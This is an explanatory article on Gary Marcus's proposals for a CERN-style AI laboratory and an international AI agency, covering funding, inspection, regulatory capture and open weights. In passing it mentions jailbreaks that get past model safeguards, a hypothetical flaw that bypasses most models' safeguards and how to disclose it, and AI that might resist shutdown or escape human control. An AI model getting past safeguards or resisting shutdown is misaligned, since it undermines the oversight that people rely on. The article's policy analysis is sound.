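# Gary Marcus's proposals for a CERN for AI and an international AI agency

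## What laboratory did Marcus propose in 2017, and why?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of the dominant methods in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 he proposed a large international laboratory for collaborative AI research, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. The idea became known as a "CERN for AI". His reasons at the time were mostly scientific. He thought that AI research had stalled on its hardest problems, and that a few companies would own any results. In 2023 he also called for an international agency to help govern AI, and his case for the laboratory shifted towards safety.

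Marcus came to AI through research on how children learn language. In the early 1990s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied how children learn the English past tense. They compared the children with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections until their output fits a set of examples. Marcus recalled in a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), that the networks handled new cases well when these resembled their examples and badly when they did not. He raised the same objection in 2012, when deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to take over the field. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and according to Joyner (2017), in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial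 Intelligence Contrarian*, he then launched Uber's AI research laboratory.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is near Geneva. It grew out of an effort after the Second World War to pursue science for peace, according to *Inside the Multibillion-Dollar Battle for CERN's Future*. Its member states fund it, and the CERN Council governs it. An international convention sets its annual budget of almost 1.5 billion Swiss francs ($1.7 billion), which pays for machines that no university could afford. The biggest, the Large Hadron Collider, cost $4.75 billion to build, according to a 2008 figure in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science*.

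### The proposal in Geneva

Marcus was already unhappy with what companies chose to work on. In an interview that spring with the podcast The Flux, he discussed how little corporate research had to do with what society needs from AI and how hard it was for a start-up to compete with Google's resources.

Marcus proposed a remedy on 7 June 2017, at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, ran the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, which organises prize competitions. About 500 people from governments, companies, universities, UN agencies and charities attended, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017).

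Marcus spent most of the talk lowering expectations. He argued that "strong" AI, meaning a general-purpose intelligence rather than a program for one narrow task, was further off than the audience believed. Deep learning had brought real progress in perception, especially in labelling images, but much less in language, reasoning or common sense. He offered the humanitarian organisations in the room a rule of thumb that a machine has a fighting chance at a mental task if a person can do it in under a second and somebody can collect an enormous number of directly relevant examples.

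Marcus proposed the laboratory in the last few minutes of his talk. He pointed to nearby CERN, where, in the wording reported by TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), thousands of researchers from over 20 countries tackle "problems that industry might otherwise neglect". He said that maybe AI needed a model like that. He gave no budget, site, rules for running it or first project. According to ITU's rough transcript, he then asked the audience for something like Charity Navigator, a service that rates charities, so that AI researchers could find out which problems most deserved their time.

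Marcus repeated the proposal on a panel two days later and, in July, in an opinion article for *The New York Times*. A survey of European AI policy later credited the idea to him alone but described the laboratory as pan-European, although in Geneva he had called for a global collaboration.

### Problems that nobody owns

His first reason in the talk was that intelligence has many components, so progress in AI would need psychologists, specialists in neural networks and in older kinds of AI, and experts in security and program verification working together. He doubted that any single laboratory could hold them all.

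Universities were badly placed to assemble such a group because academic laboratories work too independently of one another. On the 9 June panel, recorded in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), Marcus attributed this to the typical academic goal of finding a niche separate from everybody else's. Although that is a sensible way to build a career, it works poorly for building a system whose parts have to fit together.

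Google and Facebook could afford whatever they liked, Marcus told Carnegie Council, but they had their own priorities, and Facebook's had been to get more users. Corporate laboratories tended to look for things they could sell using the latest technique. So a problem like curing cancer might be too big for a professor and too far from the advertising business for these companies to pursue.

This argument depends on companies' incentives, which can change. It holds for a given problem only until a rich company decides that the problem is central to its business, as several later did with language. The argument also assumes that existing methods would not produce strong AI however much money went into them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a textbook on AI, disputed part of that claim in Geneva. Marcus had said there had been no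 progress at all towards strong AI. Russell replied that general-purpose AI would need many conceptual components and that some already existed, such as formal logic, which was about 2,500 years old.

### Who should own AI

Marcus's second reason was about ownership. He told the summit that AI should ideally be a public good and not the property of "one corporation or eight individuals". He meant that the benefits of AI should be open to everyone and that no small group should control it. This is looser than the economists' definition of a public good, which is something that anyone can use without leaving less for others. The "eight individuals" probably echoed Salil Shetty of Amnesty International, who had said earlier in the same session that eight people held as much wealth as 3.6 billion others.

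Marcus's immediate worry was patents. Companies such as Google were patenting very basic ideas in AI, and in his view some of these patents were indefensible. He thought a start-up might one day be sued over an idea twice as old as Google, though many people believed Google would never use its patents to sue. By 2021 his worry extended beyond patents, and he asked what it would mean for society if Google worked out general intelligence and did not share it.

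Marcus's two reasons are independent. If companies solve the hard problems by themselves, the first reason fails and the second becomes more pressing. But the second reason does not by itself call for a laboratory, because governments could also address concentrated ownership through patent or competition law. A public laboratory would widen access only if it kept up with the private ones and shared what it found, which Marcus said little about in Geneva. In reply, Russell agreed that major advances should stay in the public domain, but said it remained to be seen whether a new institution with a very large staff was the way to keep them there.

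### Teaching a machine to read medicine

In the 2021 interview, Marcus said others had taken up versions of his suggestion without the part he considered essential, a shared mission "that rallies a lot of people around a single problem" or a small set of problems. He had suggested language understanding for medicine as the mission.

Parts of this idea had already come up at the 9 June panel in Geneva. At the start, the moderator asked everyone in the room for one use of AI in no more than five words, and Marcus answered "Healthcare, automated scientific reasoning". A little later, a speaker not named in the transcript, probably Marcus, said that existing AI could not help to cure cancer because it was basically illiterate and could not read the scientific literature.

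Medical researchers publish far more than anyone can read. Software could already find every article that mentions both COVID-19 and DNA, but Marcus wanted a system that could read a report of an experiment, tell whether it had a control group, understand what the researchers had learned, and combine the result with another study.

Suppose a paper reports that two thirds of the patients who took a new drug recovered. The number means little until the reader knows how many similar patients recovered without the drug. The paper may describe this control group in a different paragraph and under another name, or the study may not have had one, so the system can't rely on matching keywords to find it. To combine the paper with a second one, the system must also judge whether both teams gave comparable doses to comparable patients and meant the same thing by "recovered", which keyword matching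 can't establish either.

Much of what the system needs is also missing from the text, because writers leave out what their readers already know. In Marcus's favourite example, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word). They gave it a short story about a thirsty person who tops up a glass of cranberry juice with grape juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. A human reader knows that mixing two harmless drinks gives another harmless drink. Such a mistake is harmless in a game of make-believe but could do serious harm in medicine, where physiology and toxicology impose real constraints.

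Marcus therefore wanted a shared knowledge base, a large store of explicit facts and rules about how the world works. The best-known attempt to build one was Cyc, a project of the computer scientist Doug Lenat, and Marcus admitted that it had not become what Lenat hoped. He still thought that AI needed something like it, and that nobody wanted to build it alone. The builder would have to pay for years of tedious work, and if the result were open, competitors could use it for free. Governments often fund projects of this kind.

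A store of facts needs a program that can reason over it, and for this Marcus suggested neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He said that networks learn well from raw data but are terrible at abstract reasoning, while symbolic programs have the opposite strengths. In a program that reads medical papers, the network might handle the many ways authors describe a trial, while the symbolic part would store a statement such as "this study had no control group" in a form that other parts of the program could check and use. Marcus thought companies had some incentive to develop such hybrids, but not enough.

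Marcus insisted on one mission because none of these pieces is worth much without the others. If everyone in the laboratory pursued a private niche, it would just be a bigger university department. He wanted AI researchers to share the attitude he saw at CERN, where people get their publications but see themselves as part of a large collective effort. He thought AI would likewise take "a little bit of me but a lot of us".

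The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Physicists cooperate at CERN partly because nobody can run the experiment without the collider. A laboratory with no such machine needs its researchers to agree on the goal and, to a fair degree, on the method. AI researchers had no such agreement. Marcus told the Geneva audience about his running debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who hoped that intelligence would emerge from a network that watched a great deal of video. Marcus wished him luck but doubted that it would work. A laboratory built around knowledge bases and neurosymbolic methods would have spent public money on Marcus's side of that debate.

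### The bill

The obvious objection was funding. It came up at the summit, although accounts differ on who raised it and whether it was about Marcus's proposal. *Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reports that Robert Opp of the World Food Programme responded to the CERN proposal by asking who would pay for it and whether a government agency would have to invest. In the ITU transcript, an unnamed panellist asks the question earlier in the session, about AI-for-good projects in general. Marcus named no funder in his talk on 7 June or when he defended the idea two days later.

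That defence was a reply to Russell. In the closing session, also recorded in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), Russell doubted that CERN was the right metaphor, because countries had set it up when physicists needed a "$65 billion piece of equipment" and AI needed nothing of the kind. A member of the audience, evidently Marcus, answered that the figure was about ten times too high and should be $7.5 billion. (The American Academy's figure is lower still, at $4.75 billion.) He added that the price of equipment was irrelevant because the proposal was about collaboration and public ownership. Kenny's article says Marcus agreed with Russell that the laboratory would not need immense spending on equipment, but in the transcript he agreed only in part. He said that maybe AI did not need a multibillion-dollar machine, but that problems such as common sense and natural language might still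 need a large joint effort.

It was reasonable for both of them to think that in 2017. It is much harder to defend in 2026, when the leading AI models are built in data centres full of specialised chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal for a European laboratory, puts the cost of setting one up at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or roughly seven times CERN's budget per year. That estimate covers the whole institution, but if a third of the money went on computing, that would still be more than it cost to build the Large Hadron Collider.

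Marcus might reply that his laboratory would be cheaper, since a knowledge base takes mainly expert labour and he had long favoured methods that learn from sparse data. But a neurosymbolic system is still partly a neural network. To build that part to the current standard, or even to test whether their hybrid beat an ordinary large model, researchers would need a lot of computing power of their own or a company willing to rent it to them.

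Russell's objection no longer holds, because AI now has an expensive machine that a university cannot buy. That makes CERN a better model than it was in 2017, but it also makes it harder to settle who pays. CERN itself is struggling to fund its planned next collider. Swissinfo reports that the first phase would cost 15 billion francs and that member states are expected to cover only half. Even with private pledges and a contribution it hopes to get from the European Union, CERN is about 4 billion francs short.

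## What would the international agency proposed in 2023 do?

Six years after the Geneva talk, Marcus called for a different kind of body, one that would help govern AI without having to build it. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using a large language model, a technology that Marcus considered unreliable. On 18 April 2023, *The Economist* published an essay in which Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" (IAAI).

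### Rules and tools

Existing AI systems could already cause or worsen most of the harms that concerned Marcus and Reuel. *AI Experts Call for International Agency to Tackle AI Risks* (Abo Marq, 2023) lists biased output, election interference, false medical information and cybercrime, which the European police agency Europol had warned about. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* adds the design of new toxins. Marcus and Reuel also mentioned a long-term risk to humanity, but only as something others "speculate" about. They pointed out that OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4, its best model at the time, listed 12 concerns without concrete solutions.

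Governments were responding, but separately. They had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in the past year, and Italy had banned ChatGPT. (Marcus later misstated the figure as 37 countries in an interview for Fox News' *Do we need a UN for AI?*) As evidence of public support, the essay cited a poll by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which 91% of 13,000 people in 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management. That is easy to agree with, and someone who does may still prefer to leave the management to their own government.

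The IAAI would have "guidance and buy-in" from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and society at large. It would look for technical solutions as well as policies, because a rule against biased chatbots has little effect if nobody can measure the bias.

The agency would help work out policy on "off-label" uses of chatbots and develop tools for auditing the systems. Marcus and Reuel took the term from medicine, where it means prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. One of the essay's examples was hiring. An auditor can test a simple hiring program by changing one entry, such as the applicant's sex, and seeing whether the score changes. This is much harder when a manager pastes a candidate's entire file into ChatGPT and asks for an opinion, because the file may reveal the candidate's sex in many places and OpenAI may never learn that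 anyone used its chatbot this way.

Their other example was misinformation. On the policy side, the agency could ask how governments might penalise people who spread it on a wide scale. On the technical side, it could develop software to detect it automatically, which would take a lot of new research because existing AI was better at producing misinformation than at spotting it.

### Would it inspect anyone?

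In both examples, the agency would bring experts together, build tools and advise governments. Marcus and Reuel did not give it the power to inspect companies, license models or fine anyone.

The idea that the agency would carry out inspections comes from one of the essay's two precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights over nuclear programmes. The other precedent, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), advises states, which then make their own laws. The essay called this "a softer kind of model". Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, took the essay to leave both models open, which is the fair reading.

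Others made the agency sound more powerful. Fox News described it as a "United Nations-like agency to regulate" AI, and TED's summary of Marcus's talk that month, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), also said it would regulate the technology. The Decoder mentioned inspection rights only for the IAEA, but a quick reader could easily assume the IAAI would have them too. OpenAI's leaders added to the confusion in May 2023 with a separate proposal for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This body really would "inspect systems, require audits", as quoted by Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

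Marcus himself thought the agency could start as a voluntary one. His slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund that spring, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, include an international agency with the note "voluntary is a good start; maybe not enough in long run".

### Counting centrifuges

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, a country first declares how much nuclear material it has, of what type, where it is and what it is for. Inspectors then check the declaration by visiting the sites, sometimes unannounced, and keep watch between visits with seals, cameras and remote sensors. They also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared material. In 2010 the agency had about 245 inspectors, who went on roughly 2,000 missions a year.

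If inspectors find a discrepancy, the IAEA cannot punish the country. Inspectors report to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council. Countries also choose whether to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. So even the IAEA, the tougher of the two precedents, depends heavily on consent. States gave that consent as part of a bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the nuclear powers. Marcus and Reuel did not say what a country would get in return for submitting to the IAAI.

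A more basic problem is what an AI inspector would measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while an AI model's capabilities have no physical equivalent. A nuclear inspector can find enriched uranium without being able to build a bomb, but an AI inspector has to get a model to do something to find out whether it can, and may fail for lack of skill.

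The best reply is that AI models are made in physical facilities, even though the models themselves are not physical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. In one possible check it describes, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what work it is doing.

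Such a check could reveal a secret attempt to train a very powerful model. It would not have helped with either of the essay's examples, biased hiring advice and mass misinformation, because both come from how people use a model that a company has trained openly. The ICAO, with its shared standards and national enforcement, is the closer match for those problems.

### From TED to the Senate

The essay accompanied Marcus's talk at the TED conference the same month. In May he told Fox News (*AI expert taps UN officials*) that he was consulting people at the United Nations and at UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. He called the progress "spectacular" and said governments had shown interest, but did not name any. He also said the project needed money, probably from philanthropists at first.

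On 16 May Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The US Senate's record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, includes their exchange with Senator Dick Durbin about the agency. Durbin asked which part of the US government could handle AI. Marcus replied that several agencies could help, but that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and so much to keep up with. When he then brought up the IAAI, Durbin asked how an international body would get the authority to regulate everybody fairly. Marcus answered that this was "probably over my pay grade". He wanted the United States to lead and thought the whole world had to take part.

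Altman then supported the idea. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and suggested that the agency's authority might come from American power over the few companies that made competitive chips, which would let the United States set standards that other countries would need to join. This answer to Durbin's question was more concrete than Marcus's but less neutral, since it relied on American control of the supply chain. Marcus (2023) writes in *Controlling AI* that Altman had told him privately before the hearing that he liked the idea. Marcus told him to say so to the Senate and was amazed when he did.

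A month later, in written answers to the senators, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus explained how the national and global agencies would work together. The national agency would watch for new risks, coordinate existing regulators and find gaps in the law, while the global one would "coordinate international policy". He also wanted an approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale in the United States. Before releasing a system widely, a company would have to make a case that it was safe, and outside experts could ask for more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Audits would continue after release, and licensing and watermarking would help trace who was liable for any harm.

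The *Economist* essay does not include these powers, which Marcus mostly assigned to national governments. He did not rule out applying them globally. In an interview for GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, he described the FDA model as something for each nation, then added "and maybe we do this globally".

### One model or 190

Marcus thought that companies had a selfish reason to support the agency. Training a large model is expensive and uses a lot of energy. He told the Senate that if every country made its own rules, a company might have to train 190 models, or more if US states such as Missouri and California also had different rules.

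This is an exaggeration, because a company can meet many local rules by filtering a model's answers or giving it different instructions, which costs far less than training a new one. Rules about training data are the exception. Marcus recommended that companies use copyrighted work only if the owner had opted in. If one country adopted that rule and another did not, a company would have to train two models or follow the stricter rule everywhere. With common rules, companies would also avoid having to report slightly different information to a dozen regulators.

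The public would gain for other reasons. Marcus told Fox News that no country, especially a small one, could deal with all the threats alone, and a large company is more likely to take a rule seriously if many countries adopt it together. But the public benefits only if the rule is good, whereas almost any uniform rule that isn't too strict helps companies. A bad rule would also be harder to escape if it applied everywhere.

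### Who decides what is true?

Roger Koppl objected to the agency in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a commentary for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. He argued that experts with the power to identify misinformation would sooner or later abuse it. He conceded that governments, not the IAAI, would impose any penalties, but thought this made little difference because a ruler who wanted to silence a critic could cite the agency's verdict and claim the decision was not political. Koppl also asked who would represent "society at large" and who would choose them.

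The essay's wording is milder than Marcus's account of it. Marcus and Reuel suggested that the agency might consider how to penalise the wide-scale spreading of misinformation, which falls well short of telling individuals what they may believe. But Marcus went further in his Fox News interview, saying he hoped the agency would get countries to "figure out common penalties". He did not define misinformation or propose any protection for speech that a government merely dislikes. On representation, he agreed that "wealthy and high-prestige people" should not decide for everybody else, and he experimented with public discussions on Twitter, but he was unsure how the agency would incorporate public input.

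Koppl is less convincing when he imagines the agency watching over everyone who uses AI. The reviews and audits Marcus described were for companies releasing systems on a large scale. Penalties for spreading misinformation could still reach ordinary users, though, so a narrower agency would be easier to defend. It could test models and develop detection tools, and leave the law on speech alone. Such an agency would also partly answer Nabil's objection in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single agency with a very broad remit would struggle with the differing political values of the UN's members.

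### The companies at the table

While Koppl mainly feared governments and experts, Marcus worried more about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them. He feared rules that would "entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity". He was troubled that Vice President Kamala Harris had met technology executives in May with scientists scarcely mentioned. He believed Altman was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but thought this did not matter because other companies would still race ahead. As a remedy, he proposed giving independent scientists, ethicists and civil society a real say, and having outsiders audit the products.

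Marcus and Reuel wanted large technology companies to support the IAAI, but an agency that needs their goodwill will find it hard to overrule them. The essay did not settle how many votes companies would have, if any, or how much of the budget they could provide.

Marcus's next step was partly meant to get around both the companies and the slowness of treaties. In July 2023 he returned to the AI for Good summit in Geneva and announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI (CATAI), which he was launching with Reuel and the researcher Karen Bakker. Its first philanthropic partner was Omidyar Network. Marcus called the plan "governance-in-a-box" in *Jumpstarting AI Governance*. The centre would offer tools, training and advice on regulating AI, at minimal cost, to countries that lacked the expertise. If enough of them adopted the same procedures, companies would have to take notice.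 The plan was more practical than the IAAI and needed no treaty, but it relied on donors, and each country would still have to enforce the rules itself.

Altman's enthusiasm for regulation cooled. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to Congress in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. The suspicion of regulatory capture has lasted longer. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic support some regulation that could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. Marcus's light treatment of small releases would protect a start-up at first, but once its product became popular, it would face the same safety review as Google with far fewer people to prepare for it.

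## How did the argument turn to safety, and what became of openness?

In 2023 Marcus promoted an agency and a centre, neither of which was a laboratory. The CERN idea returned that year, partly because others took it up as a way to make AI safe. Marcus recalled in June 2023 that his 2017 article had met with "relatively little response". By then the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was calling for a CERN for AI and an equivalent of the IAEA.

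Marcus's priorities had shifted too. That spring he endorsed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI models. He explained in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he had doubts about the letter's details but wanted researchers to slow down and work on making AI trustworthy. At the Senate hearing in May he asked for money for safety research and not just for bigger models, according to a transcript from Hygo News. He and Reuel had also reused part of his 2017 argument in their *Economist* essay, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. They wrote that tools for detecting misinformation would benefit the public but might not interest companies enough, so an independent body should support the work.

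### From medicine to safety

Marcus revived his proposal for a laboratory in October 2023, in the newsletter essay *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*. A few days earlier, the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and dozens of others had called for safety reviews before release, licensing, and far more money for safety research. They thought some of the technical problems were "unlikely to be solved by simply making AI systems more capable", a point Marcus had been making for years.

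Marcus later wrote that in 2017 he had been thinking about medicine, not safety as such. He now applied the same reasoning to safety, which he saw as another problem too complex for any single laboratory and not profitable enough for the big companies. Every large technology company was making some effort, he said, but all of it together "hasn't yielded all that much".

As evidence, he listed three failures. Nobody could guarantee that a large language model would stick to facts. Nor could anyone guarantee that users wouldn't jailbreak it, or get around its safeguards, and researchers had just published a fast, automated way to do so. Finally, no AI system could reliably anticipate the harm its recommendations might cause. A machine that can't tell what would do harm can't obey Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people.

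Marcus traces such failures to the way neural networks learn. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained a small network to repeat even numbers written in binary. The network could repeat some even numbers it had never seen, but it failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the network had never had to produce a final 1. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse thousands of dangerous requests may still answer one that looks unlike any of them.

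The best remedy Marcus had seen was Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles. He called it clever but inadequate, because the model applying the principles is still a large language model and can still reason badly.

Marcus's claim that companies neglect these problems is stronger for some problems than for others. A company that sells a chatbot to law firms has a strong reason to stop it from inventing facts. Marcus told Hoffmann that a company that can't eliminate such inventions has limited commercial potential. Companies have less reason to act when the harm falls on other people, such as a pensioner whom a criminal defrauds using a jailbroken chatbot.

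Marcus developed this point in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (MIT Press, September 2024). In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Hendrix (2024) reports Marcus's argument that AI companies want the public to absorb the damage from misinformation, cybercrime and cloned voices "without them paying a nickel". Marcus also wants stricter liability laws. These would give companies a stronger reason to do the research themselves, which would weaken the case for a public laboratory.

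The lack of progress is also ambiguous evidence for a public laboratory. A well-funded one should do better if companies failed because they did not try hard enough, but it may get stuck too if they failed because nobody knows how to solve the problem.

### Deepfakes and runaway machines

The British government was about to hold a summit on AI safety, and Marcus thought its agenda focused too much on future machines that might escape human control. He considered that worry legitimate, but argued that a system need not be superintelligent to cause serious trouble, and pointed to reports that faked recordings might have influenced the recent election in Slovakia. He wanted governments to address both present harms and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he supported a "CERN for AI safety" provided it balanced the two.

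This condition makes the laboratory harder to design. Marcus had said in 2021 that a single shared mission was essential, and "safety" is not a single mission. Studying election deepfakes requires different skills and data from studying whether a machine might resist being switched off. The laboratory could regain its focus by choosing one technical problem that underlies many risks. Marcus had suggested one in his written answers to the Senate, where he asked for research on AI that can reason about human values. He also said that generative AI was a poor basis for such AI, so this mission would again commit public money to his side of a scientific dispute.

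*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that AI safety is held back mainly by weak enforcement and a lack of political will, and that more research would not fix either. It recommends an international treaty with red lines, followed by a body to verify compliance. Marcus wanted enforcement as well as research, and inspectors can't do much without good tests, which take research to develop. Still, the objection is a good reason not to wait for the laboratory, because governments can ban a dangerous use of AI before anyone knows how to build a safe system.

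### Three bodies compared

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published three months before Marcus's essay, describes a similar "AI Safety Project" modelled partly on CERN. The project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced AI models. Marcus's essay does not mention such access, although his laboratory would need it to study the models that companies keep on their own servers.

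Marcus left out much else, as the table shows. The entry on what the 2017 laboratory would publish comes from his *New York Times* article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. In it he praised CERN's scientists for sharing their results with the world rather than only with one country or corporation.

| | Laboratory (2017) | Agency (April 2023) | Safety laboratory (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Solve a hard problem, above all teaching machines to read | Find rules and technical tools for safe AI | Research on AI safety, covering present and future risks |
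| **Participants** | Scientists from many countries; he did not say which countries | Governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and the public | He did not say |
| **Ownership** | A public good; he did not name a legal owner | A neutral non-profit | He did not say |
| **What is published** | Results, as at CERN; he did not mention code or models | He did not say | He did not say |
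| **Power over companies** | He did not mention any | He did not say; he cited both a strong and a weak precedent | He did not say |

Marcus may have expected readers to assume that his 2017 answers on ownership and publication still applied. The answer on ownership does, but the one on publication doesn't, because a better method for reading medical papers is fairly hard to misuse, while a paper on how safeguards fail may help someone break them.

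### Four meanings of "open"

An "open" laboratory could mean four things:

- **Shared findings.** The laboratory publishes what its researchers learn. Companies have become more reluctant to do this. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* reports that Google DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of its papers.
- **Published code.** The laboratory releases the programs it used to train or test a model.
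- **Open weights.** The laboratory releases the trained model itself, as a file of billions of numbers. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately or customise it, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.
- **Open membership.** Any country can join.

International membership, shared findings, public code and public model weights are separate kinds of openness, and a laboratory can have any of them without the others. One with members from every country might still keep its findings secret. If a laboratory published its code but not its weights, a rich company could repeat the work, but a university that could not afford the training run would gain much less. In 2017 Marcus asked for shared findings and, more loosely, for international membership.

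### One flaw, many models

Suppose the laboratory finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards of most leading models because their developers trained them in similar ways.

If the lab publishes everything about a flaw at once, every developer can start on a repair, including small developers nobody would have thought to warn. Other scientists can check the result, and a hospital that uses one of the affected models can switch it off. But criminals can also read the paper and use the flaw immediately, while a repair may take months if the model has to be retrained.

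The laboratory could instead warn developers privately and publish after a fixed period, as security researchers often do with software bugs. This gives developers time to fix a problem before it becomes public, and a deadline for doing so. But somebody has to decide whom to warn, and a longer list makes a leak more likely. A country outside the laboratory might reasonably ask why its companies were warned last. The deadline may also arrive before anyone has found a fix.

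Keeping a flaw in an AI model secret avoids showing criminals how to exploit it, but protects people only until someone else finds the same flaw. Meanwhile, developers go on selling vulnerable models, and customers can't judge the risk. A member government might also be tempted to keep the flaw secret so that its spies can use it.

Delayed disclosure is the best default, at least for models that run on a company's own servers, where fixing one copy protects everybody. It achieves less for open-weight models, because a developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. But the flaw also matters less in those models, since a skilled user can often remove their safeguards with further training.

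### Marcus on open weights

Marcus has consistently wanted outsiders to be able to examine AI models, but he has no settled position on whether the models should be available for anyone to download.

In November 2023, Marcus complained in *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk* that a giant company, evidently Meta, was pushing out open models to raise its profile. It had no outside oversight, and nobody could be sure that the models would not help people make bioweapons or spread misinformation. Marcus found it "terrifying" that one company could make this decision for all of humanity. He asked for more patience in weighing the risks against the benefits, but not for a ban. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues the opposite in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, that openness makes a technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny.

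*Taming Silicon Valley* is mainly about corporate power. The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future* calls it "less about science and more about power", and Marcus's interview with Hoffmann about the book doesn't discuss open weights. Disliking corporate power doesn't settle whether weights should be open. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, but that nobody can then stop criminals from using it. Their victims would have trouble making anyone pay, which was Marcus's complaint in the book.

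By July 2026 Marcus had moved a long way towards openness. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that he considered largely on a par with the best American ones. In *China has all but caught up* he considered seven options for the US government. He thought a ban on open models would be futile because they would survive on the dark web and in countries that allowed them. Another option was for the government to buy OpenAI and Anthropic cheaply and turn them into national laboratories, but he feared that the government might use their data for mass surveillance.

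Marcus's preferred option was a CERN for AI, and his argument for it was no longer mainly about safety. Much as in 2017, he wanted an international effort in medicine and science that would make AI a public good. He added that companies had built AI from the public's work, largely without paying for it. China's president, Xi Jinping, had just called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai. Marcus was not sure whether Xi meant it but saw a chance for a deal.

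As part of that deal, he suggested that the United States outlaw closed-source AI. Every developer would have to share its weights, architecture and training data with accredited scientists and research organisations. The general public would not get the files, so the proposal is easier to reconcile with his fears of 2023 than open weights would be. But a single accredited scientist could copy the weights and post them online. Marcus did not say who would grant accreditation or what would happen after a leak.

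Three weeks later, Marcus complained that open weights reveal too little. Meta had released new open-weight models on 10 August (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), and *The New York Times* had called them open-source. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Marcus compared an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe. The buyer can add icing but can't change the ingredients. He preferred models such as the Allen Institute's Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron, whose makers also publish the training data and methods. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) had drawn the same distinction a few days earlier.

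The missing recipe limits safety research. A researcher who suspects that a model would be safer if it had never learned from Reddit would have to remove the Reddit posts from the training data and train the model again, which she can't do with the weights alone. She also can't check whether the answers to a safety test were in the training data, in which case a good score would mean little.

Marcus also wanted regulators to be able to see which instructions relevant to bioweapons a model had learned from. Full publication would be a bad way to do this, because everyone else could read the instructions too. In his 2023 written answers to the Senate, he proposed that government inspectors be able to ask whether a given artwork was in a model's training data, with the company paying for the inspection. Letting inspectors ask about bioweapons in the same way would be better than full publication.

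### Publish or protect

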